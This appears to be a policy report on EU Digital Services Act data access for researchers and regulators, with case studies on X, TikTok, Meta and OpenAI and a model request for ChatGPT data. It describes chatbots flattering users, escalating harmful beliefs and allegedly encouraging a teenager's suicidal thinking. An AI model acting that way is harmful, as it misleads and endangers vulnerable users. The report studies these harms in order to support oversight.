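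Companies also withdrew their official tools. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023. The company, now called X, then sold API access, and its "Pro" tier cost at least $5,000 a month. At that price, the data for a three-year doctoral project would have cost $180,000. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

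### Two routes to data

Article 40 of the DSA offers one route to public data and another to internal data.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can request | What anyone can see on the service, such as posts and their like counts | What the company holds but does not publish |
| Who can apply | Any researcher who meets the conditions | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
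| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company is established |
| In use since | August 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

To access public data, researchers must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need to study systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025). Access to internal data opened much later because it depended on detailed rules, which the Commission published only in July 2025.

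### Disputes over public data

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to the Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), X approved no application until 26 January 2024, almost five months after its duties began. X turned down researchers because they worked outside the EU, although their projects concerned risks in the EU. It asked another applicant three times to confirm that a study would cover only misinformation about elections. Most rejected applicants received a standard email that gave no specific reasons.

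X had mentioned only three employees working on researchers' applications for data, all part-time. By May 2024, according to Marsh and Seiling, it had accepted 4.7% of the applications. The Commission also objected to X's small data quotas and its ban on scraping, the automated copying of public pages. It held that researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking first.

In the action plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X promises free data access, faster decisions on requests, and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow. The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures,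 and the Commission responded by clarifying several points. X has appealed against the decision. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that X may have offered the remedies mainly to avoid daily penalties, and that a successful appeal could change the duties the remedies are meant to meet.

Other companies have resisted too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued over its research, asked each platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts, about the simplest request the law allows. Every platform refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech*. In October 2025, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* that TikTok and Meta appeared to be denying researchers adequate access to public data.

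Researchers can also sue. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin organisation that studies elections, has done so twice. It applied to X in April 2024 for data on the German election. X refused that November, and DRI went to court in February 2025. The Berlin Regional Court initially ordered X to hand over the data, according to GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference*, but DRI eventually lost because the court thought DRI had waited too long to claim urgency.

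For Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, DRI gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. Another judge at the same court ruled that it should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European base. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains how DRI won on appeal. The higher court treated the denial of data as a tort, or civil wrong, and tort claims need not be brought in the defendant's home country. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals count as researchers and that DRI was too activist to qualify. On 17 February, it ordered X to provide access without quotas until the end of June.

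The ruling established that researchers can enforce this right themselves, though other German courts can rule differently. DRI won less than eight weeks before the vote. A researcher who wanted to study a chatbot update could easily lose the same amount of time in court.

Figures on approved applications vary widely. A Wired story, reproduced in Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, cites a tracker of 46 applications, of which companies had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of its 13, while X had rejected 11 of its 23. Researchers report to the tracker voluntarily, so it misses most cases. TikTok said it had approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025.

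Approval also doesn't guarantee useful data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test with scripted accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post the feeds delivered, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's tool excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that the company sends to a web browser. On both services, most of the missing fields described the companies' own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that a post had been ranked lower.

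Researchers would need those fields to learn what a feed is optimized for. Bekavac and Palmieri could identify the gaps because they had collected the posts independently. Researchers studying ChatGPT can check the company's data in this way only for conversations that they conduct themselves or that users donate.

### A vetted request step by step

Researchers have to request internal data through a formal procedure. Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague at two Dutch universities were among the first to try it. They suspected that hidden influencer marketing and paid livestreams on TikTok had amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably return, internal data on reported content and reshares outside the app, and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

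Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough. They then apply through an EU portal, specifying which data they need, for what period and why. Specifying the data is difficult because they have to guess what the company stores. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called these superficial in a September 2026 keynote, as *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports.

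An application can go to the regulator in the researchers' own country or to the one where the company is established, which for most very large platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The Dutch team applied to its national regulator, which could give only a preliminary opinion. The Irish regulator makes the decision, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

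1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent from commercial interests;
3. disclose their funding;
4. show that they can protect the data;
5. justify the amount of data and the period;
6. study systemic risks or the measures against them;
7. publish the results free of charge.

The Irish regulator refused the Dutch team's request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after the team applied. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that the team failed five of the seven conditions. It had not proved that its members were university researchers, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that a request is closer to a legal filing than a grant application, and that a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff should help write it. The request failed before it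 reached TikTok, although Wired attributed the refusal to the company.

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a reasoned request, which orders it to provide the data within a set period. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, which the DSA allows only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that providing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, and the two sides can go to mediation. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that a company that thinks the researchers should get nothing may have to challenge the request in the Irish courts, within tight time limits.

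The regulator also decides how researchers get access. The company may transfer the data to the university, or the researchers may have to analyse it in a secure environment and take out only approved results. Secure environments protect users but can hamper the research. TikTok required civil society groups to use one for public data, and Democracy Reporting International (2025) complained that it prevented meaningful analysis. Researchers must meet the conditions throughout the project, because the regulator can end their access at any time.

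### The first year, and a request about generated answers

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. A Commission official said at the time that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a keynote four months later, Weller still reported no approvals.

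AlgorithmWatch made one of the first applications in October 2025, when it asked for Google's data on AI Overviews. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the generated summary and stay on Google. If people stop visiting websites, publishers could lose the income that pays for reliable reporting, which AlgorithmWatch considers a systemic risk to media pluralism.

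AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the organisation applied for data through Germany's regulator. Regulators had approved no requests by mid-September 2026, so AlgorithmWatch had by then waited at least ten and a half months. It had also made a request about chatbots in February 2024, before that June's European Parliament elections, but the procedure did not start until 16 months after the vote.

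The Google request is a useful model for ChatGPT because it concerns generated answers and can be met with counts instead of personal search histories. It also shows why researchers need a record of product changes. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily obtained summaries about German politics, some of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. By late October, such summaries appeared less often. Average traffic over the whole autumn would combine the two periods, and researchers could not separate them without knowing when Google made the change. Even perfect traffic data would not show whether Google had tuned the summaries to keep people on its own pages.

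### What companies object to

Companies' main objection is privacy. This concern has some basis, because data that an academic's quiz app collected from tens of millions of Facebook users ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But X's argument that its public data was too sensitive for researchers was weak, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out, because X sold the same data to anyone who paid for the Pro tier. Deleted posts are a harder case. Users may reasonably want posts they delete to disappear, but researchers studying illegal content need the posts that platforms and users remove. Strict rules on storage and publication deal with this better than excluding all deleted posts.

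Companies also say that researchers would handle data carelessly. The vetting rules already address this, perhaps too strictly. Weller's list of requirements included international information security standards, and Iamnitchi told Wired that most universities lack the isolated computers that many application forms require. These requirements mainly burden smaller institutions, which may have good research questions.

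The strongest objection to releasing internal data is that it could reveal trade secrets. A rival could learn something from the exact weights OpenAI gives its reward signals or from a detailed account of how it trains a model. The DSA addresses this by changing how researchers get access. Researchers could view exact weights in a secure environment and publish only the effects, or the company could describe a signal without giving its weight. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a count of users who showed signs of distress after an update.

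### Public data from ChatGPT

From January 2027, researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for public data, but there isn't much of it. Users can turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. These pages are unrepresentative of conversations in general, because people tend to share ones that are funny, impressive or alarming. Some users have also shared more than they meant to. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared chats, after personal conversations turned up in search results. Researchers might find striking examples of sycophancy in shared pages, but they could not use them to estimate how common it is.

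ChatGPT's citations are more promising. Each user sees the sources for their own answers, and researchers can collect many more by asking questions from their own accounts. They could then measure which newspapers or government sites ChatGPT cites and how this changes after an update. But OpenAI's data on how often ChatGPT cited each site across all its real conversations is internal. OpenAI's directory of custom GPTs is public, and its advertisement repository should be too, unless the DSA's unclear wording on search engines prevents this.

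A broad definition of public data would not solve the problem. For feeds, Bekavac and Palmieri would count as public everything a platform recommends to users and all the information it sends to their devices. That is reasonable for published posts, but for ChatGPT the same rule would cover a stranger's questions about a medical test or a divorce. Researchers therefore have to get most of the relevant evidence through vetted access.

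### A model request to OpenAI

Suppose a university team applies in July 2027 to study whether changes to ChatGPT made the chatbot more sycophantic or its users more dependent, and whether OpenAI's safeguards detected the problem. The central part of its application could read as follows.

> OpenAI should provide four sets of data for every version of ChatGPT that users in the EU received between 1 January and 30 June 2027, including changes to the system prompt. First, the release records should give the launch date, what changed, every measure that staff compared before the launch, the values that would have stopped it, and any objections that staff or testers recorded. Second, the A/B test results should give the length of each test, the number of users in each group, and the average difference and margin of error for every measure collected, including approval ratings, return visits and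 time spent. Third, for each training signal based on users' reactions, OpenAI should state what it scored, when OpenAI introduced or changed it, and either its relative weight or the measured effect of removing it. Fourth, for each version and week, OpenAI should report the share of conversations that its classifiers flagged for sycophancy, emotional dependence or delusion, with and without web search, together with the classifiers' instructions and error rates. The request covers no conversation text or records of individual users, and OpenAI should withhold any figure based on fewer than 100 people.

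The application must connect each item to systemic risks. The connection is most direct for item 4, because the DSA's list of risks includes serious negative consequences for people's mental well-being. Items 1 and 2 also have a good legal basis. Article 40(4), quoted in CRC's *Data access for vetted researchers*, covers research into whether a company's measures against risks are adequate and effective. If OpenAI presents its pre-launch tests as a safeguard, researchers need the results to judge whether they work. A recital of the Commission's detailed rules also names A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request.

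Item 3 is the most vulnerable to challenge, because OpenAI could object that a reward signal is a design choice and not a risk. But Article 34 requires companies to consider how their algorithmic systems influence risks, and in the X case the Commission required only that research contribute to understanding those risks. A thumbs-up signal that may have made a chatbot more flattering is clearly relevant to them.

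OpenAI might also argue that a definition is not "data". The DSA never defines the word, and companies interpret it as predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). The team could reply that nobody can interpret the test results in item 2 without knowing what OpenAI had trained each version to do. If the regulator rejected that argument, items 1, 2 and 4 would still be useful.

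The designation's scope is uncertain, and if it covers only search, OpenAI may refuse to provide figures on other conversations. Item 4 therefore separates conversations with and without web search, so that a dispute over one group need not delay data on the other. The first half of 2027 is also a safer period to request than April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Researchers would learn a great deal from the records of that launch, but OpenAI could object that the DSA's duties did not yet apply to ChatGPT. A separate application would be a better way to test that objection.

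The team should find proportionality easier to prove than in the Dutch case, because it requests totals for six months and no personal records. It would still need to prove its affiliation and funding and describe its security. Ireland's regulator would probably decide the case, since OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, and the team would then have to file every document in English or Irish.

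If the team applied on 1 July 2027, the 80 working days would end in late October. An objection from OpenAI and the regulator's reply could take another month, not counting any mediation or court case. The process has not gone smoothly for anyone so far, but if it did for this team, the data might arrive around the end of 2027.

Suppose researchers then learned that OpenAI added a new approval signal in March, that return visits rose in the A/B test, and that twice as many conversations were flagged for dependence. This would be much better evidence about ChatGPT's optimization target than any behavioural test could provide, but it would not be conclusive if OpenAI had changed memory or the system prompt in the same release. This is why item 3 includes the effect of removing a signal as an alternative to its weight.

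### Studying conversations without reading them

Item 4 depends on studying private conversations without anyone reading them. Chatbot companies already do this. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in a December 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a further check looks for remaining private information. Anthropic's researchers then see topics such as "help with job applications" and the size of each group. In a test on invented conversations whose topics the team knew in advance, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

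In June 2025, Anthropic used Clio to study emotional conversations and found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involved emotional support, advice or companionship. OpenAI prefers classifiers for categories chosen beforehand, which Phang and colleagues used in their study of emotional use. In September 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to about a million ChatGPT conversations and assigned 1.9% of messages to relationships and personal reflection. The two percentages are not comparable because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted messages, and they used different definitions.

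OpenAI came closer to measuring harm in October 2025, when it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. The figures requested in item 4 are of this kind, but a researcher would need them for every version and week.

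Grouping works well for discovering topics nobody thought to look for, such as a new kind of delusion. Classifiers are better for comparing versions, because their categories stay the same. An overseer should want a fixed set of classifiers for routine reporting and occasional grouping to find unexpected problems.

A minimum group size prevents anyone from identifying people in small groups, but it also hides information. Suppose 100,000 people use ChatGPT in one of the EU's smaller languages, and 0.15% of them, or 150, show signs of attachment. That figure could appear in the results because it is above the minimum of 100. If OpenAI then divided the users equally between an old and a new version, each group would contain only about 75 such people. The results would omit the comparison for that language, and researchers would have to combine several weeks or languages to make one.

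Comparing two tables can reveal individuals even in large groups. If one table gave 140 flagged users in a region and another gave 139 flagged adults there, a reader could infer that the region had one flagged minor. Companies can prevent this by rounding the figures or adding a little random noise. Neither would make much difference to weekly rates across the whole EU.

### What outsiders still cannot verify

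Researchers who receive only aggregate figures have to trust the company's choice of which conversations to include. OpenAI's study of a million conversations left out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Some of these exclusions had good privacy reasons, but they also removed minors and probably some of the most troubled conversations. If users deleted more conversations after an update, the rate of flagged conversations could fall even though users were no better off.

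They also have to trust the classifier. The share of conversations it flags is:

flagged share = (share of real cases × share of those that the classifier catches) + (share of other conversations × share of those that it flags by mistake)

Suppose 0.15% of conversations involve real dependence, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 0.22% of all conversations. If real dependence doubles to 0.30%, the flagged share rises to about 0.34%, an increase of only about 55%. If dependence stays at 0.15% but the company adjusts the classifier so that it wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, the flagged share rises to about 0.32%. Without a record of changes to the classifier, a researcher could hardly distinguish a more harmful chatbot from a less accurate classifier. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running the same classifier on old and new conversations,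 if it still had the old ones.

Researchers could check the classifier by writing 200 conversations, half of them with clear signs of dependence, and having OpenAI run it on them. This would reveal the error rates without exposing any user's data. But invented conversations are often easier to classify than real ones, so a regulator should also have trained staff check a small random sample of real conversations under strict confidentiality.

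An omitted record is harder to detect than an inaccurate classifier. If OpenAI ran 12 A/B tests before a launch and supplied 10, vetted researchers could not tell from those 10 that two were missing. They also could not tell from the launch file that it left out a return-visit figure managers had discussed in a meeting. Researchers cannot search the company's email or question its staff, but the Commission can demand internal documents, and courts can order companies to produce them, as one did with ChatGPT logs in a copyright case.

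## Documents obtained by regulators and courts

The European Commission can obtain a company's emails, test logs and launch files, and so can the other side in a lawsuit if a judge agrees. Staff recorded in these documents what they were trying to increase and what they would not give up for it. A researcher who suspects that a company left two tests out of its data cannot search its records for them.

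### What the Commission can demand

Article 40(3) of the DSA requires a company to explain its algorithms and their testing to regulators. This explanation is only the company's own account, but other articles let the Commission check it.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it might seek from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Request information from the company, or from others in business who may have it, including the company's auditor | Reward weights, instructions to raters, launch criteria |
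| 69 | Enter premises, copy records, and require access to and explanations of IT systems and algorithms | Staff messages about a launch, the full log of A/B tests |
| 72 | Order access to databases and algorithms, and order the company to keep documents | Classifier results over time, records of versions about to be withdrawn |

Article 69, reproduced in *Power to conduct inspections*, covers records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", so it includes staff chats as well as paper files. Inspectors can also look for what a company omitted, for instance by searching the log of its testing system. A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to an Article 67 request risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.

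Under Article 72(1), quoted in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), the Commission may order access to "databases and algorithms" and require a company to keep documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. A similar order would be even more valuable for a chatbot if it also covered the parameters of retired versions.

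The Commission can use these powers only to supervise and enforce the DSA. To inspect OpenAI over what ChatGPT is optimized for, it would have to connect that to a duty under the DSA, such as assessing risks to users' well-being. OpenAI could contest questions about conversations that involve no web search.

### Two sets of findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations made the app addictive. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition.

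According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), investigators analysed TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, and its answers to several requests for information. They also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. They said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

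The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, adapt its recommender system, and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The second set, published on 6 November 2026, is also preliminary and concerns the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more similar videos to a person interested in a topic such as sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system.

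Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. If they had chosen videos that broke the rules, TikTok could have treated the problem as a moderation failure and promised to delete more. One such clip is harmless, so if seeing a hundred of them does damage, the likely cause is the repetition, which the recommender controls.

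The team obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is encouraging for chatbot oversight, because a chatbot's parameters are much harder to interpret than a ranking formula. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot yet judge how good the tests were.

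### What TikTok had already written down

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok named the risk of "Concentrated Content" and acknowledged that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok did not rate this risk separately but included it in a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok gave the whole category an inherent risk rating of "Medium-High" and a residual rating of "Medium".

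TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, supposed to stop the feed from recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. The assessment doesn't state how much repetition they allow. To support the residual rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so these figures don't show whether it works. A count of the similar videos a user saw in a row, before and after TikTok introduced the models, would have been far better evidence.

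The Commission preliminarily concluded that dispersion did not reduce repetition enough. It also found that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues could not establish this from their scripted accounts, but the Commission had internal documents. If the finding stands, it will illustrate what compelled evidence can add to a behavioural audit.

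Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the changes the Commission has in mind. TikTok could rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would directly change what the algorithm optimizes for. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". It can now examine the Commission's file and reply.

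### Instagram, Facebook and the legal doubts

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Meta. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook was still open.

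It is uncertain whether courts will uphold such findings. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that nobody could have deduced from Articles 34 and 35 that autoplay must be off by default, because the articles mention neither autoplay nor addictive design. The Commission could have issued guidelines first, as Article 35(3) allows. On this view, the findings are mainly a way to pressure Meta to negotiate.

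The foreseeability objection is strong against the specific remedies but weaker against the finding that the companies assessed their risks badly. Article 34 expressly tells companies to consider the design of their recommender systems, and TikTok should have expected to have to measure a risk it had named itself. The Commission has fined two companies for handling systemic risks inadequately: Temu in May and AliExpress, which was fined €550 million, in July (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*). But both cases concerned illegal products, which other laws define. No law defines how much flattery is too much, so OpenAI could make the foreseeability argument more forcefully than Meta, unless the Commission publishes guidelines on chatbots first.

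According to Verfassungsblog, about 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine in the X case. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's rabbit holes around April 2028, more than four years after it opened the investigation. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than half that time.

Checking compliance would still be a problem after a final decision. Chapman wants measurable targets and independent monitoring that uses companies' own data. An order to make a chatbot "less engagement-oriented" would need both, because otherwise the company could drop one reward signal and keep choosing which versions to release by how many users came back.

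### The Facebook files and the American lawsuits

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them that September. The documents included Facebook's scoring rule. After a change in 2018, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Facebook called the resulting target "meaningful social interactions".

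Facebook's weights resembled those Twitter later published, but Haugen's documents also contained the arguments about them. The Washington Post reported that Facebook's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity did not fall. An employee wrote in another document that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not launch one proposed fix widely if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

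Such a note is better evidence of a target than any list of weights, because it records what the company did when the target conflicted with something else. Leaked documents can also mislead. Press reports emphasized a slide stating that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, a limit that the slide's headline had left out.

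American lawsuits have since produced a larger set of documents. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares them with Meta's and TikTok's 2025 risk assessments under the DSA. TikTok's assessment presents its screen-time tools as an important safeguard. Internal documents show that TikTok's leaders initially required that new tools reduce use by no more than 5%, so a tool that reduced it further could fail the company's approval process. For a teenager who spends four hours a day on the app, 5% is 12 minutes.

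The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* gives further figures that the DSA reports lacked. Between 77% and 91% of TikTok's American users kept the default daily reminder on, but only 1.5% turned on the optional screen-time breaks. When TikTok showed people a video suggesting a break, more than 90% skipped it within five seconds. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional break feature. Both companies could therefore have reported how well these safeguards worked.

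Relying on excerpts from these documents is risky. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that 10 million minors spent over six hours a day on TikTok, but it also associates that amount of use with the top 1% of minors, which would imply a billion minors on the app. The two figures may come from documents with different dates or definitions, but a reader of the excerpts can't tell. Chapman and Steinberg caution that the documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments.

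Companies' internal experiments can be the most revealing records. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok review of a control group, about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. According to Martin, the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't establish that withholding the changes caused his death. But comparing the control group with other users could have measured the effect of the changes, which TikTok's public assessment never did.

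Long-running control groups would be useful for chatbots, but withholding a change from a tenth of users is very hard to justify once staff have good reason to think it prevents serious harm. A regulator could require a rule, set in advance, for when such a trial must stop.

Juries can also act on this evidence. In March 2026 jurors in California held Meta and YouTube responsible for harm that resulted from design features such as infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations (Shahi, Shelby and Monsivais, *After Liability*, 2026). MLex, a regulatory news service, expects European investigations to draw on material from the American trials. But settlements can prevent the release of documents. TikTok and Snap settled just before the same trial, so the public did not hear their executives questioned in it.

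### Orders and lawsuits against chatbot companies

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies "monetize user engagement", how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. These questions address what the companies optimize for more directly than anything in the DSA's list of risks. To answer honestly, a company would have to describe which measures of use matter to its business and whether they influence its approval of characters.

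The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. It must protect trade secrets and usually reports its findings in aggregated or anonymous form, so a reader might learn that several companies used return visits to choose between models without learning whether OpenAI was one of them.

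Lawsuits name the company, but their evidence depends on what each side can obtain. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months, and that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. It also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to launch the model before a competing Google product. An amended complaint from October accuses the company of weakening its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged.

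OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Both accounts of the conversations could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still encourage someone in the next reply.

The allegations about the release rest largely on press reports and OpenAI's published rules, so the evidence for them is weaker than the TikTok and Meta documents, which came from the companies' own files. To prove the allegations, the family's lawyers would need the testing schedule, the launch approval and the messages of whoever shortened the tests. They can request these in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, but cases often end before that happens. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over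 harm to teenagers, including one brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in 2024.

TikTok's 5% limit suggests what lawyers and regulators should look for at a chatbot company. Suppose OpenAI had a rule that no fix for sycophancy could reduce weekly return visits by more than 1%. Even if its reward signals included no measure of engagement and it kept its public promise not to optimize for time spent, the rule would still limit how honest ChatGPT could become. A request for "all metrics used as targets" might miss such a rule. A better request would also cover the metrics that a change must not worsen and the changes the company abandoned for that reason.

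### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations brought a copyright case against OpenAI for training its models on their articles. They wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles, and first sought 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, but later objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations.

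It argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. It also pointed out that each log contained a complete conversation, in which a person may reveal much more than in a single question.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in the sample, with identifying details removed. She refused to change the order in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. The court considered even conversations without copied articles relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. It found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting access gave users enough protection.

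Stein also reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. This is true, but few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The argument about relevance is stronger and would apply equally to an inquiry into sycophancy, because an overseer who received only the conversations that a company considered flattering could not calculate how common flattery was.

If the sample were spread evenly over its 24 months, it would contain about 830,000 conversations a month. A harm in 0.15% of them would appear about 1,250 times a month, which is enough to compare the months before and after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. But the news organisations can use the logs only for their case, and the sample ends five months before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Dependence would also be hard to study if the logs did not link each user's conversations over time. The Commission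 would have to order its own sample, preferably with a random code for each user and a label for each model version.

### What a rabbit hole would be in a conversation

A close chatbot equivalent of TikTok's rabbit hole is a run of replies that keep endorsing or strengthening the same harmful belief or mood, although each would be acceptable alone. Repetition of a topic is a poor sign of trouble, because someone who is writing a thesis or has just received a diagnosis may want 200 replies on one subject.

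An investigator could rate how strongly each message states the belief, from 0 to 10, and calculate for each reply:

push = strength of the belief in the chatbot's reply − strength in the user's previous message

Suppose a user writes that a colleague may dislike them, which rates 3. The chatbot suggests that the colleague probably resents them, which rates 4. The user accepts each suggestion and the chatbot goes one point further each time, so after six exchanges it describes a plot against the user, which rates 9. If the user had supplied each new step and the chatbot had merely agreed, the push would have been zero. The agreement would still be sycophantic and possibly harmful, but the user would be leading the escalation.

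The preliminary findings against TikTok suggest some more specific comparisons.

| Preliminary finding about TikTok | Possible equivalent in a chatbot | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The feed repeats lawful videos on a painful theme | Replies keep strengthening one belief or mood | Whole conversations, rated turn by turn |
| "Not interested" may not change the feed | The user asks for blunt answers, but flattery returns | Repeated tests that count the turns until it returns |
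| Viewing time outranks the user's choice | Rewards for approval outweigh the user's instruction | Reward weights and results of training without the reward |
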